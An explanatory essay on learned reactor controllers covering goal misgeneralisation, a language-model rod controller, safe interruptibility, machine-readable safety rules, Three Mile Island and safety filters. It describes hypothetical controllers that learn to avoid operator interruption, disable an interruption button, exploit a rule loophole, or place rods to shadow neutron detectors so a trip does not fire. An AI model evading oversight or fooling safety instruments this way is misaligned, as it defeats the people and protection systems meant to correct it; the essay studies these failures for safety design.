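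Running right had worked as well as seeking the coin in every training level, and was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect programs to learn a substitute goal when it depends on simpler features than the real goal, or when it is met more often along the way. In another game, the program earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so picking up every key was useful. When keys outnumbered chests, the program still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

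A test score can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline program collected the randomly placed coin in 55.5 per cent of levels, and the standard trained program did less than 4 percentage points better. The paper suggests that even this small advantage may have come from avoiding hazards rather than seeking the coin.

More varied training helped. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level, and the program then handled coins placed anywhere. Mazes required more variation. A program that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept heading there until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

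### How it could happen in a reactor

In this constructed example, a policy earns reward for holding a reactor's power at its target. It observes the neutron detectors and also the rise in the coolant's temperature as it passes through the core. In steady conditions, the power is

P = F · c · ΔT

where F is the coolant's mass flow, c is its heat capacity and ΔT is the temperature rise. If the simulator always keeps F constant, power and temperature rise stay in proportion. A policy that steadies the temperature rise then scores about as well as one that steadies power.

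Now suppose the plant is at full power and its pumps start delivering 10 per cent more coolant. The coolant's temperature rise shrinks, so the policy pulls rods out until the rise returns to its previous value. This takes power to 110 per cent, above the usual trip setpoint of about 109 per cent. The neutron detectors show the increase in power, but the policy has learned to rely on the thermometers.

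A small network like this hardly has aims in the everyday sense, but Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't require them. A program meets it if the pursuit of some reward explains its behaviour in new conditions better than an arbitrary rule does, and if it scores badly on the reward its designers intended. Engineers can test for this in a simulator by separating quantities that normally move together and watching which one the program brings back to its target.

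The coin results suggest that varying the flow in a small share of training runs might prevent the fault, though the 2 per cent figure comes from a video game and is not a reliable guide for reactors. The designers would also have to recognise that flow needs varying. A reactor simulator holds many quantities constant, and keeping any of them constant could hide a similar substitution.

### A rod controller with a favourite bank

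*Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports that a controller for a simulated reactor showed a preference nobody had asked for. The controller is a small language model, with 360 million parameters, trained to write control-rod commands as text. The simulated pressurised-water reactor has two banks, which are groups of rods that move together. Bank 1 starts fully withdrawn, at 180 steps, and bank 2 starts partly inserted, at 100. Given a target power, the model writes a position, a start time and a speed for each bank. A simulator called KOMODO carries out the command and returns the final power. The model cannot observe or correct the move while it is happening.

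The model learned by imitation, first from rod commands alone and then from commands paired with the power changes they produced. Lee and colleagues trained it on datasets of three sizes and ran each version 2,000 times on new targets.

| Training examples | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final power within 1% of target | 6.0% | 26.2% | 92.0% |
| Final power within 5% of target | 36.9% | 83.9% | 97.4% |
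| Runs that missed by more than 10% | 771 | 89 | 0 |
| Runs that moved bank 2 alone | 78% | 71% | 76% |
| Runs that moved either bank alone | 95% | 94% | 96% |

About 30 per cent of the training examples moved bank 1 alone, 30 per cent moved bank 2 alone, 30 per cent started both banks together, and 10 per cent started them at different times. In the tests, the largest model moved bank 2 alone in 76 per cent of runs.

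The paper's abstract gives a different figure, 95 per cent, for "a single-bank strategy", which reads as though one family accounted for nearly all the runs. That figure makes sense only if it combines the runs that moved only bank 1 with those that moved only bank 2. Those two families already made up 60 per cent of the training examples, so the shift is real but smaller than the abstract suggests. The paper also claims that the largest model's worst error was under 2 per cent, which cannot be right because 53 of that model's 2,000 runs missed by more than 5 per cent.

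Lee and colleagues interpret the preference for Bank 2 as a robust choice. Bank 2 starts where each step of movement has a large effect on reactivity, so short moves can produce most power changes. They argue that the model discovered this strategy and that human operators do much the same. The largest model almost always landed within 5 per cent of the target when it moved a single bank, but did so in only 23 of its 75 attempts to start both banks together.

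Nobody specified this preference for bank 2, and there are good reasons to doubt that the model chose the bank for its reliability. The version trained on 1,000 examples already moved bank 2 alone in 78 per cent of runs, although most of its runs failed. Those bank 2 commands accounted for 576 of its 771 worst misses. The training examples were all successful commands, and the simulator tested the model's own commands only after training, so the model had no failures from which to learn which kind of command was safer.

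Lee and colleagues also suggest that the model saved two-bank moves for cases that needed them. But all its misses, including the 52 failed two-bank moves, came from tests that called for a power change of 10 per cent or less, where a second bank should be least necessary.

The preference for moving bank 2 alone may have a simpler explanation in the order in which the model writes its numbers. It writes bank 1's position first. In the examples that move only bank 2, that number should always be 180, because bank 1 stays where it started. In the other examples, it is spread over many values. If the software picks the most likely number at each step, it will often write 180, which leaves only bank 2 to move. This would produce the preference at every dataset size, without the model selecting for reliability. This explanation is a conjecture because it depends on how the software picks numbers.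 If it drew them at random in proportion to their likelihood, its choices would stay closer to the training mix.

Lee and colleagues tested their explanation by swapping the starting positions of the banks. They trained a new version on both arrangements and included the positions in its input. With the banks swapped, the share of runs that moved bank 1 alone rose from 18 to 41 per cent, which supports the physical explanation. But moving bank 2 alone was still more common, at 47 per cent. They attribute this to bank 1 having more rod assemblies in the simulated core, six against four, which makes fine adjustments harder, but a habit that came from the writing order could produce the same pattern.

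The preference isn't goal misgeneralisation as Langosco and colleagues define it, because the model scored well. It could still harm the plant, since using one bank for most moves concentrates wear on its drives. The test measured only final power, not wear or how evenly the core produced that power. Lee and colleagues also didn't test what the model would do if bank 2 jammed. They say the study didn't cover faulty sensors, worn actuators, multi-step procedures or estimates of the model's own uncertainty. They propose using the model to suggest commands that a person or another program would check in a simulator, and they don't present it as safe on its own.

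### The cost of a trip

A controller rewarded for keeping the plant running has a reason to avoid shutdown, because a reinforcement learner receives less reward when someone ends a trial early (*Enter the Matrix*, 2017).

Suppose a controller earns 1 point for every minute of operation, and a trip takes the reactor off the grid for two days, or 2,880 minutes. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, the outage reduces the controller's discounted total by about 100 points. With a factor of 0.9999, the reduction is about 2,500 points. A designer might well choose the higher factor so that the controller plans for xenon, which builds up over hours, but this also makes the penalty for a trip 25 times as large.

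Usually this incentive does what the designers want, because the obvious way to avoid trips is to stay away from the limits. But the protection system trips the reactor on a measurement. If T is the true value of some quantity, e is the instrument's error and L is the setpoint, the reactor trips when

T + e > L

A reward that counts only minutes without a trip depends on the sum T + e, so a policy that keeps T low can earn the same reward as one that makes e more negative.

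Control rods can affect a reactor's power reading. Many power reactors measure neutron power with detectors outside the core, which mostly pick up neutrons from the nearest fuel. Inserting rods close to a detector therefore lowers its reading for a given total power. Engineers call this rod shadowing and correct for it. In a hypothetical case, a disturbance raises true power to 112 per cent of full power, and the reactor is set to shut down automatically when the detectors read 109 per cent. Accurate detectors would trigger the shutdown. If a control policy has already moved rods so that the detectors read 5 per cent low, they show 106.4 per cent and the reactor keeps running. Training would favour this arrangement of rods simply because those runs last longer.

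The isolation between the control and protection systems wouldn't prevent this, because the controller influences the detectors through the core, not through a wire. The behaviour is less likely, though, because a policy could learn it only in a simulator that models shadowing, or by continuing to learn in the plant. Plants also have detectors on different sides of the core and regularly check their readings against the heat the reactor produces. In a simulator, designers can also penalise the true power directly, which separates the two policies, but a controller that learns in a real plant has only the measurements.

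### Safe interruptibility

Operators can also switch to manual and move the rods themselves, which stops the controller without tripping the reactor. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to keep a learning program from learning to prevent or seek such interruptions.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, an operator shuts it down and carries it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors and sort boxes, although the operator only wanted to keep it dry.

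Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the program's actions. They call a program safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. This definition concerns what the program learns, so the override has to come from equipment that the program cannot block.

A small calculation shows how a program can come to avoid interruption. The program can earn 0.9 points a step in a place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 point a step on a route where an operator may force it into a move worth nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first option is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, and the second is worth 2 without interruptions. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the second option's value falls to 1.75 or less. A program that takes interruptions into account then gives up a tenth of its reward to stay where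 nobody interrupts. A safely interruptible program keeps taking the 1-point route.

Whether a learning algorithm has the property depends on how it values the future. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-term reward from taking action a in state s. After each step they move that estimate towards a new figure:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

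Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a″)

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, while Sarsa uses a″, the action actually taken next. If an operator has taken over, a″ is the operator's action, and Sarsa lowers the values of the states that led there, whereas Q-learning's update does not use the operator's action.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn from the program's own policy instead of the operator's. The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and a program that keeps trying every action. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several learners at once, makes the same assumption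 about exploration. A real reactor doesn't fit these assumptions. Its temperatures vary continuously, it cannot return to an earlier state once its fuel is damaged, and nobody would let a controller try every action.

An algorithm is off-policy if it can learn about one policy while following another, as Q-learning does. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) showed that this label doesn't predict how an algorithm responds when its actions are modified. One extension of Sarsa is on-policy but ends up matching Q-learning, while other on-policy methods behave differently. Engineers therefore have to examine the update rule of the particular algorithm they use.

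Reactor researchers often use newer algorithms than these. Lee and Kim's *Autonomous Power-Increase Operation for a Small Modular Reactor Based on Task Analysis* uses proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly to raise reward. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test problems, classes the basic version as not safely interruptible. El-Genk, Schriener and Shaheen's *Remote Control and Autonomous Operation of the Very-Small, Long-Life, Modular (VSLLIM) Microreactor* uses soft actor-critic, which in its standard form draws the next action from its current policy when it updates its estimates, much as the corrected Sarsa does. This resemblance is encouraging, but the 2016 proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover tables of values, not neural networks.

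None of this removes the incentive to avoid trips. If a trip ends the episode, there is no next state to value, so Q-learning's update target is just the reward r. Q-learning then learns to avoid trips as it would any other loss. Designers wouldn't want a controller that ignored trips anyway, since it would have no reason to keep away from the setpoints. They want the controller to avoid the conditions that justify a trip and to leave the instruments alone. Penalising unsafe values of the true physical quantities in the simulator comes closer to that than penalising the trip.

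### Small controllers and larger ones

Most of this concern does not apply to a small controller that stops learning before installation. Orseau and Armstrong note that a policy is safely interruptible if engineers train it first and add the interruptions afterwards. El-Genk and colleagues' network is feedforward, meaning its output depends only on its present inputs, so it cannot store a record of earlier takeovers. It also moves only control rods, so it cannot hold a trip breaker closed or change a setpoint.

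A fixed policy can still retain harmful behavior learned in training, such as arranging rods so that they shadow a detector. If the reactor has only a few groups of rods, engineers can check the possible arrangements by comparing the detector readings with the true power in a detailed simulation. This is much easier than working out what aims a network has learned.

The concern grows if the controller can act on more than the rods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a problem in which the program has a 50 per cent chance of being interrupted on one tile, but gets the highest reward by pressing a button that disables the interruption. Software that could recalibrate instruments or take a protection channel out of service for maintenance would have the equivalent of that button, which a controller limited to the rods lacks. A longer planning horizon adds to the incentive, as the two-day outage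 shows.

Learning during operation may matter most, because every operator takeover then becomes training data. If operators step in mainly during fast power changes, an algorithm like Sarsa could learn to make only slow ones, and the controller would follow grid demand less and less well. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted periods from the data is likely to introduce another bias.

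*Enter the Matrix* proposes moving the program into a simulated world during an interruption, where it keeps collecting reward as if it had not been interrupted. A plant with a digital twin could try this by having the controller run the twin while the operators run the reactor. But the twin's errors would then distort what the controller learns, and at PUR-1 those errors were fairly large.

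## How can safety rules be written so that a machine can follow them?

Regulators and plant owners write a reactor's operating rules for trained people, who use judgement to fill gaps in the wording. A program can follow a rule only if it is written as a condition that the program can calculate from the plant's measurements. The limit on uneven power between the top and bottom of the core is a good rule to translate into this form, because it comes with deadlines, exceptions and a fallback.

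### One rule as a formula

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes model operating rules, which plants adapt. For Westinghouse pressurised-water reactors, the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021) limit the axial flux difference, ΔI. Detectors outside the core count neutrons near its top and bottom, and ΔI is the top reading minus the bottom reading, as a percentage. It measures the same imbalance between the top and bottom of the core as the axial shape index in Bang and Kim's study, but with the opposite sign and scaled by power.

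Operators must keep ΔI inside a band around a target, ΔI*. The NRC leaves the width of the band to a separate document for each plant. *Axial Flux Difference*, a page on an educational site, gives 5 points either side of the target as an example. With that width, the rule becomes a state constraint, a condition on the plant's state x at a single moment:

h(x) = |ΔI − ΔI*| − 5 ≤ 0

The value of h is negative inside the band, zero at its edge and positive outside, so it also shows how close the plant is to breaking the rule. Model predictive control accepts constraints in this form directly.

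The short formula leaves out some details. Under the NRC's rule, ΔI counts as outside the band only when at least two detector channels show it there, so h has to use the second-largest deviation among the channels, not the largest or the average. The target also changes as the fuel burns. Operators update it after every 31 days' worth of full-power operation and scale it down in proportion when the reactor runs at lower power. A controller with an outdated target would enforce the wrong band.

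The rule exists because the accident analyses assume that power is distributed as the band requires when an accident begins, according to the NRC's commentary on an earlier edition (NRC, 2001). A core outside the band may be undamaged, but if a pipe broke at that moment, the calculations showing that the fuel would survive might no longer apply. A policy trained in a simulator without accidents would never encounter any harm from breaking this rule, so designers have to state it explicitly.

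### Adding the deadlines

On its own, h ≤ 0 is stricter than the real rule. At 90 per cent of full power or more, operators have 15 minutes to bring ΔI back into the band. If they fail, they have another 15 minutes to reduce power below 90 per cent. The NRC allows the first 15 minutes because the distribution of xenon changes little in that time. Between 50 and 90 per cent power, ΔI may be outside the band for a total of one hour in any 24, provided it stays within a wider set of limits. Below 50 per cent, it may leave the band freely, but between 15 and 50 per cent each minute outside counts as half a minute towards the hour. A controller that treated the band as absolute might cut power or move the rods abruptly to avoid excursions that the rule permits.

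Signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, can express deadlines of this kind. It adds operators for time to ordinary conditions: □ means "at all times" and ◇ means "at some time", and numbers in brackets give the period. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) points out that the logic uses real time instead of numbered steps, so a rule stays the same if engineers make the controller sample the plant more often. With P for power as a percentage and time in minutes, the high-power part of the flux rule is

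□ [ (P ≥ 90 and h > 0) → ( ◇[0,15] (h ≤ 0) or ◇[0,30] (P < 90) ) ]

Whenever power is at least 90 per cent and ΔI is outside the band, either ΔI must return to it within 15 minutes or power must fall below 90 per cent within 30 minutes.

This version has a loophole. A controller could keep ΔI outside the band for 14 minutes, bring it back for an instant, and leave again all day long. Under the NRC's rule those minutes would add to the one-hour total, but the total restricts operation only between 50 and 90 per cent power. An example in *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) contains the remedy. Whenever an oven passes 400 degrees, it must drop below 400 within a second and then stay below for ten seconds. The equivalent for the reactor replaces ◇[0,15] (h ≤ 0) with

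◇[0,15] □[0,30] (h ≤ 0)

so that ΔI has to return within 15 minutes and then stay inside the band for 30. The figure of 30 is invented for this example. Designers would have to choose it themselves and defend the choice, because the written rule contains no such number.

Deadlines also determine how far ahead the software must predict. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* calculates this by adding up the nested time limits. For the flux rule, that is 15 + 30 = 45 minutes from the start of an excursion, so a predictive controller that predicts only two minutes ahead cannot check whether its plan satisfies the rule. Some methods can't accept the flux rule at all. The one in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Time Interval Decomposition* (2022), for example, doesn't allow one time operator to be nested inside another.

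The one-hour allowance is harder still, because the logic has no operator that adds up time. Designers have to add a counter, D, for the penalty minutes of the previous 24 hours, and then require

□ [ (50 ≤ P < 90) → D ≤ 60 ]

A policy that observes only the present power and ΔI cannot follow this rule, because the same readings may be allowed at noon and forbidden at one o'clock. It also needs D as an input. To plan ahead, it needs the times when each past minute will drop out of the 24-hour window.

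The program also needs an exemption for calibration. Operators regularly calibrate the outside detectors against detectors inside the core, which requires letting ΔI vary, so the rule exempts up to 16 hours of operation for this work. A program that enforced the band without the exemption would block the calibration that keeps its measurement of ΔI accurate.

A formula in this logic can also produce a score, called its robustness, which measures how far a run is from breaking the rule. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* describes a version that training algorithms can optimise directly. For the condition "inside the band", the score is −h. For "at some time within 15 minutes", it is the highest value of −h during those minutes. If ΔI starts 7 points from its target and comes within 3 points by minute 14, the score is 2. The score is the same if ΔI gets that close by minute 2, so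 it rewards a larger margin but not a faster return. Designers who want a faster return have to specify it separately.

### Constraints during training

The standard way to train a policy under a rule is the constrained Markov decision process. It keeps the reward r and adds a cost c, which might be 1 for every minute outside the band. Training then looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

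where E is the average over many runs, γ is the discount factor and d is a budget for the cost.

Most algorithms enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on cost. The policy learns to maximise r − λc. At intervals, the algorithm compares the average cost C of recent runs with the budget and adjusts the price by

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises as long as the policy overspends and falls when it underspends. This is the integral term of a PID controller, with C as the measured value and d as the target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also covers multipliers that use the complete PID formula.

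At any moment in training, the policy is learning from a penalty in the reward, as it would if designers had picked the weight by hand. Here, designers choose the budget and training finds the weight. This is an advantage because an engineer can compare a budget in minutes per day with the plant's rules, which is impossible with a weight of 12 or 1,200.

Researchers turn strict limits into costs partly because this makes learning easier. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) deals with electricity grids, where a strict limit gives the learner only a pass or a fail, which hampers exploration. The paper bases its cost on the share of connection points with the wrong voltage and the share of lines over capacity. These shares don't reflect how severe each violation is. In a grid with 200 lines, a dangerously overloaded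 line adds half a percentage point, the same as a line barely over its limit.

### What an average permits

The budget in a constrained Markov decision process applies to the average over many runs, so a controller can stay within it and still be very unsafe on some days. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes limits on an expected quantity, on a probability and on every single state. The choice matters because two controllers running a reactor at full power could both let ΔI leave its band for an average of one minute a day, but in very different ways. One might let it leave for one minute every day, while the other keeps it inside for 99 days and then leaves it outside for 100 consecutive minutes on the hundredth.

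| Requirement | One minute every day | 100 minutes on one day in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 minute a day outside, on average | Met | Met |
| No time outside on at least 99% of days | Broken | Met |
| Never outside | Broken | Broken |
| Back inside within 15 minutes | Met | Broken |

The average is the same for both controllers. The second requirement, known as a chance constraint, ranks the wrong controller higher because it limits how often violations happen, not how long they last. Only the deadline matches the plant's actual rule. A designer could instead limit the average over the worst 1 per cent of days, which is 1 minute for the first controller and 100 for the second, but somebody would still have to decide how many minutes are too many.

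Discounting weakens the average further. With a factor of 0.99 per minute, a minute outside the band eight hours into a run counts less than a hundredth as much as a minute at the start. Eight hours after a cut in reactor power, xenon is close to its peak and the tilt may be hardest to control, yet violations then barely count toward the training budget.

### A chance-constrained reactor controller

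Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, trained a policy under a chance constraint for a simulated 320-megawatt reactor with pebble fuel and molten salt coolant. The policy chose the plant's power level, and three PID controllers adjusted reactivity and two pumps to reach it. The reward was the negative squared gap between power and demand. In the second salt loop, the temperature had to stay above a minimum at the heat exchanger's inlet and below a maximum at its outlet. These two limits were meant to reduce thermal stress and wear, and breaking one would not have been an accident in itself.

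A chance constraint requires that

Pr(every state in the run is safe) ≥ 1 − δ

with δ a small probability. Training algorithms work by following gradients, and this probability has no usable gradient. Sun and colleagues therefore replaced it with something stricter but easier to calculate. The chance that at least one step of a run breaks a limit can be no larger than the chances for all the steps added together. That sum equals the expected number of violations:

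Pr(any violation) ≤ Σₜ Σₖ Pr(limit k broken at step t) = expected number of violations

If each of K limits has an expected number of violations per run of at most δ, the chance of any violation in the run is at most Kδ. Limiting the average can therefore enforce a chance constraint, provided the allowed average is far below one violation per run. This makes the controller more cautious than the chance constraint requires, because an excursion that lasts 50 steps counts as 50 violations.

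The multipliers started at zero and could only rise, so early in training the policy followed demand and ignored the temperature limits. This is harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable in a plant. Sun and colleagues tested the trained policy on 30 new runs and compared it with policies trained with fixed multipliers.

| Multiplier | Share of time in violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 36.98% |
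| Fixed at 0.2 | 9.23% |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.39% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.33% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.49% |
| Learned | 0.15% |
| Learned, network with memory | 7.96% |

Learning the multipliers meant the designers didn't have to search for good values, and it led to half as many violations as the best fixed value. But the choice of network mattered far more. With the same algorithm and constraint, a network with memory of earlier inputs violated the constraint for about 50 times as long as one without. Writing the constraint into the training problem did not ensure that the trained policy met it.

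The successful policy probably lacks the guarantee that the derivation was meant to provide. Its runs lasted 2,250 steps, so a violation rate of 0.15 per cent means more than three violations per run on average. The inequality therefore only limits the chance of a violation to below some number greater than 1, which is true of any controller. Most of the 30 runs may still have been free of violations, but the study's three measures don't include the share of clean runs, which is the quantity a chance constraint limits. Sun and colleagues place their method at the lowest of three levels in a published scale of safe learning, where training encourages compliance without guaranteeing it.

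Sun and colleagues then tested the policy on SAM, a detailed simulator. They had trained it on a fast approximation because SAM takes days to compute one manoeuvre. On SAM, the policy followed demand well until the inlet temperature approached the limit that the constraint was supposed to enforce. It then began to oscillate and disturbed other parts of the plant, even though the team had capped how much its command could change per step. They suspect that the approximation, which was built from smooth changes in demand, did not capture the exponential response of reactor power to sudden moves.

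*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) uses a model of the same type of reactor but takes the limits out of the learning problem and has a separate component enforce them at every moment by changing commands. Its designers chose the three limits partly according to which quantities sensors could realistically measure and how accurately the fast model could predict them. That is sensible, but it means the rules cover what the software can measure and predict, which may not include everything that can go wrong.

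### Stability, and demands that no controller can meet

Some rules concern where the plant ends up rather than any single limit. A chemical reactor can be unstable because a warmer mixture reacts faster and releases more heat. To require that the reactor settle at a target state, engineers use a Lyapunov function, L, which is zero at that state and positive everywhere else. If L keeps falling whenever the plant is away from the target, the plant has to return there.

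Finding a Lyapunov function is usually difficult. Neto, Capron and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor*, derived one from V(s), the expected total future reward from state s, which reinforcement learning already estimates. They set L(s) = −V(s) and constrained training so that L stayed positive and did not rise over time. With this constraint, all four algorithms they tried earned more reward, overshot less and varied less than their ordinary versions.

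Part of the benefit may come from better estimates rather than from a new rule. Without discounting, V(s) = r + V(s′), where s′ is the next state, so L(s′) = L(s) + r. If rewards are never positive, as when they are penalties for error, an accurate L cannot rise, and the constraint mainly corrects inaccurate estimates. Stability also doesn't replace a temperature limit, because a reactor that overheats badly and then returns to its target still meets the Lyapunov condition.

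Every method so far assumes that the safety rules can be met. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) trains networks to imitate a slow but capable predictive controller for a reactor core, under strict limits. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) tests such networks on power demands that no controller can follow within the reactor's safety margins. The study therefore measures how badly each controller breaks the limits, using only the positive part of h. On familiar kinds of demand, the networks alone broke the limits by 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as the predictive controller did. On unfamiliar kinds, they broke them by 10 to 24 times as much, but adding a safety check reduced the ratio to about 1.

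A machine-readable rule therefore needs an instruction for when the plant cannot meet every requirement at once. One option is to minimise the total violation, but this treats a little too much tilt and a little too much temperature as interchangeable. The NRC's flux rule is better because it specifies which goal operators should sacrifice at each stage. If they cannot restore the tilt in time, they must reduce power to below 90 per cent, then below 50, and finally below 15.

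### Three Mile Island

Making a machine follow a rule perfectly helps only if the rule is right. On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

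Emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the system. Within minutes, operators cut the flow sharply because the water level in the pressuriser was rising. They had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill up, because the steam at its top cushions changes in pressure. A high level also normally means that the system has plenty of water, but this time water was boiling elsewhere in the system, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser while the total amount fell. The water around the upper part of the core boiled away, and about half the core melted.

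In the notation used for the flux rule, the operators were obeying

h(x) = level − maximum level ≤ 0

A program with this rule as a strict constraint would also have cut the flow, and probably sooner. Its designers could have proved that it never broke the rule. The level was a stand-in for the amount of water around the core, and the two had always risen and fallen together until a leak at the top of the pressuriser made the level an unreliable guide. The plant had no instrument that measured the water level in the core directly.

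It did measure temperature and pressure, which together show whether the coolant is close to boiling. Within days, US regulators told similar plants to keep the emergency pumps running until, among other conditions, the coolant was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. Written for a machine, that part is

□ [ Tsat(p) − T < 28 → injection stays on ]

where T is the coolant's temperature in degrees Celsius and Tsat(p) is its boiling point at pressure p. The new rule contradicts the old one in exactly the conditions of the accident, so it also has to rank above it. An operator may work out the ranking from the purpose of each rule. A controller has to receive it from the designers, for every pair of rules that can collide.

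### When a trip is the dangerous choice

On land, a trip (an automatic shutdown of the reactor) is the usual last resort and takes priority over everything else. *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* examines a case where that priority is doubtful. If a submarine's reactor loses a coolant pump, the safety response may drop the control rods, which makes the reactor safe but cuts off the vessel's main source of power, possibly when it needs to climb. The US Navy's inquiry into the Thresher, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, concluded that it had probably lost reactor power while flooding at depth.

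The study looks for an option between tripping the reactor and running it as before. Warm water rises and cool water sinks, so some coolant keeps circulating without pumps, and this natural circulation can support limited power. The flow is hard to model, particularly when the vessel pitches, so the researchers trained a policy in a simulator. They approximated it with a simpler model that people can read, and tested how errors in the simulation affected its performance. Because their model of the cooling loop is simplified, the study is evidence that the idea is feasible, but not that it is safe.

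The right rule for when to trip a submarine's reactor would depend on the vessel's depth, its speed, any flooding and the state of the remaining pumps, so neither "trip whenever a pump fails" nor "never trip under water" is adequate. Most of these quantities lie outside the reactor's control system. Engineers who write rules for the reactor alone leave them out, and in doing so they decide the trade-off between protecting the core and keeping the vessel under power. They may have good reasons, since a damaged core also endangers the crew, but the people responsible for the whole vessel should make that decision.

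### Searching for missing rules

Hazard analysis is a systematic way to find safety rules that nobody has written yet. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed. Older methods focus mostly on which parts could break. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as intended, as when a controller follows a misleading rule.

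Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a melted core, and the plant conditions that could lead to them. Next they draw the control structure, with every controller, human or automatic, the commands it can give and the measurements it receives. They then take each command and ask how it could be unsafe in four ways. For the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island, the answers might be:

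| How the command can be unsafe | Emergency water injection |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | No water enters while coolant escapes |
| Somebody gives it in the wrong conditions | Pumps overfill an intact system and force its valves open |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Water arrives after the core has boiled dry |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Pumps stop while coolant is still escaping |

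Analysts then reverse each entry to make a rule. The last entry becomes "do not stop injection while coolant is escaping", a rule the operators lacked. Finally, analysts ask why a controller might still give the unsafe command. Here, it might do so because it infers the amount of water from the pressuriser level, and because the valve's light shows the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. For a learned controller, analysts also examine the simulator and check whether training ever included cases where the pressuriser level rose while the amount of water fell.

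STPA might well have found the missing rule before 1979, although it is easy to fill in the right row once the accident is known. The method is thorough only about what its diagram includes. If analysts describe the plant's condition with ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 combinations, and asking four questions about each makes 4,096 questions for a single command. Software can help analysts get through the list, but the list won't reveal a relevant fact they left out. If the diagram doesn't link the position of the rods to the error in the neutron detectors, none of the questions will concern a controller that shades the detectors with its rods.

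No other method shows that a list of rules is complete either. Analysts can prove that the rules exclude every dangerous state in a model of the plant. To prove this for the plant itself, they would need to check the rules against a full list of its dangers, and having that list would make the analysis unnecessary.

Operating experience gives weaker assurance. If plants run for N reactor-years without revealing a new kind of hazard, we can be 95 per cent confident that new kinds appear less than about 3/N times per reactor-year. After 1,000 reactor-years without one, the rate could still be as high as one every 333 reactor-years, or about one every three and a half years across the 94 reactors in the United States.

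This calculation also assumes that plants will keep running as they have, which a learned controller may change. People have operated reactors under the flux rule for decades, and it does not prohibit leaving the band for 14 minutes at a time, presumably because no operator would think of running a plant that way. A controller might learn to do this during training if it earned slightly more reward.

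## Can a separate safeguard stop unsafe commands?

Training a policy to follow a safety rule does not ensure that it will, so engineers can also put a safety filter between the policy and the actuators. The filter checks every command and replaces any it cannot certify as safe.

### How a safety filter works

At each decision, a typical filter goes through four steps:

1. The policy observes the plant and proposes a command.
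2. A model predicts how the plant would respond over the next seconds or minutes.
3. The filter compares the prediction with the safety constraints.
4. If the prediction meets them all, the command passes unchanged. If not, the filter sends either the nearest command that does pass or one from a controller that engineers already trust.

None of these steps depends on how the policy works, so engineers can retrain the policy without redesigning the filter, as long as the plant and its limits stay the same.

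The idea of a separate safeguard is older than learned controllers. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs a machine, and a simpler, well-tested controller takes over when the machine gets close to a state from which the simpler one could no longer recover it. Shielding later brought a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Designers write the safety rule in temporal logic, and software works out in advance which actions to block in each state.

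Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that shields need a simplified model of the plant with a finite number of states. Filters work directly with continuous quantities such as temperature. The ideal filter would first calculate every state from which the plant can be kept safe forever, then block only the commands that would take the plant out of that set. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact calculation is impractical beyond about six continuous quantities. Even a simplified reactor model can have more than 20, so reactor filters rely on predictions over a shorter time or on control barrier functions.

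### Control barrier functions

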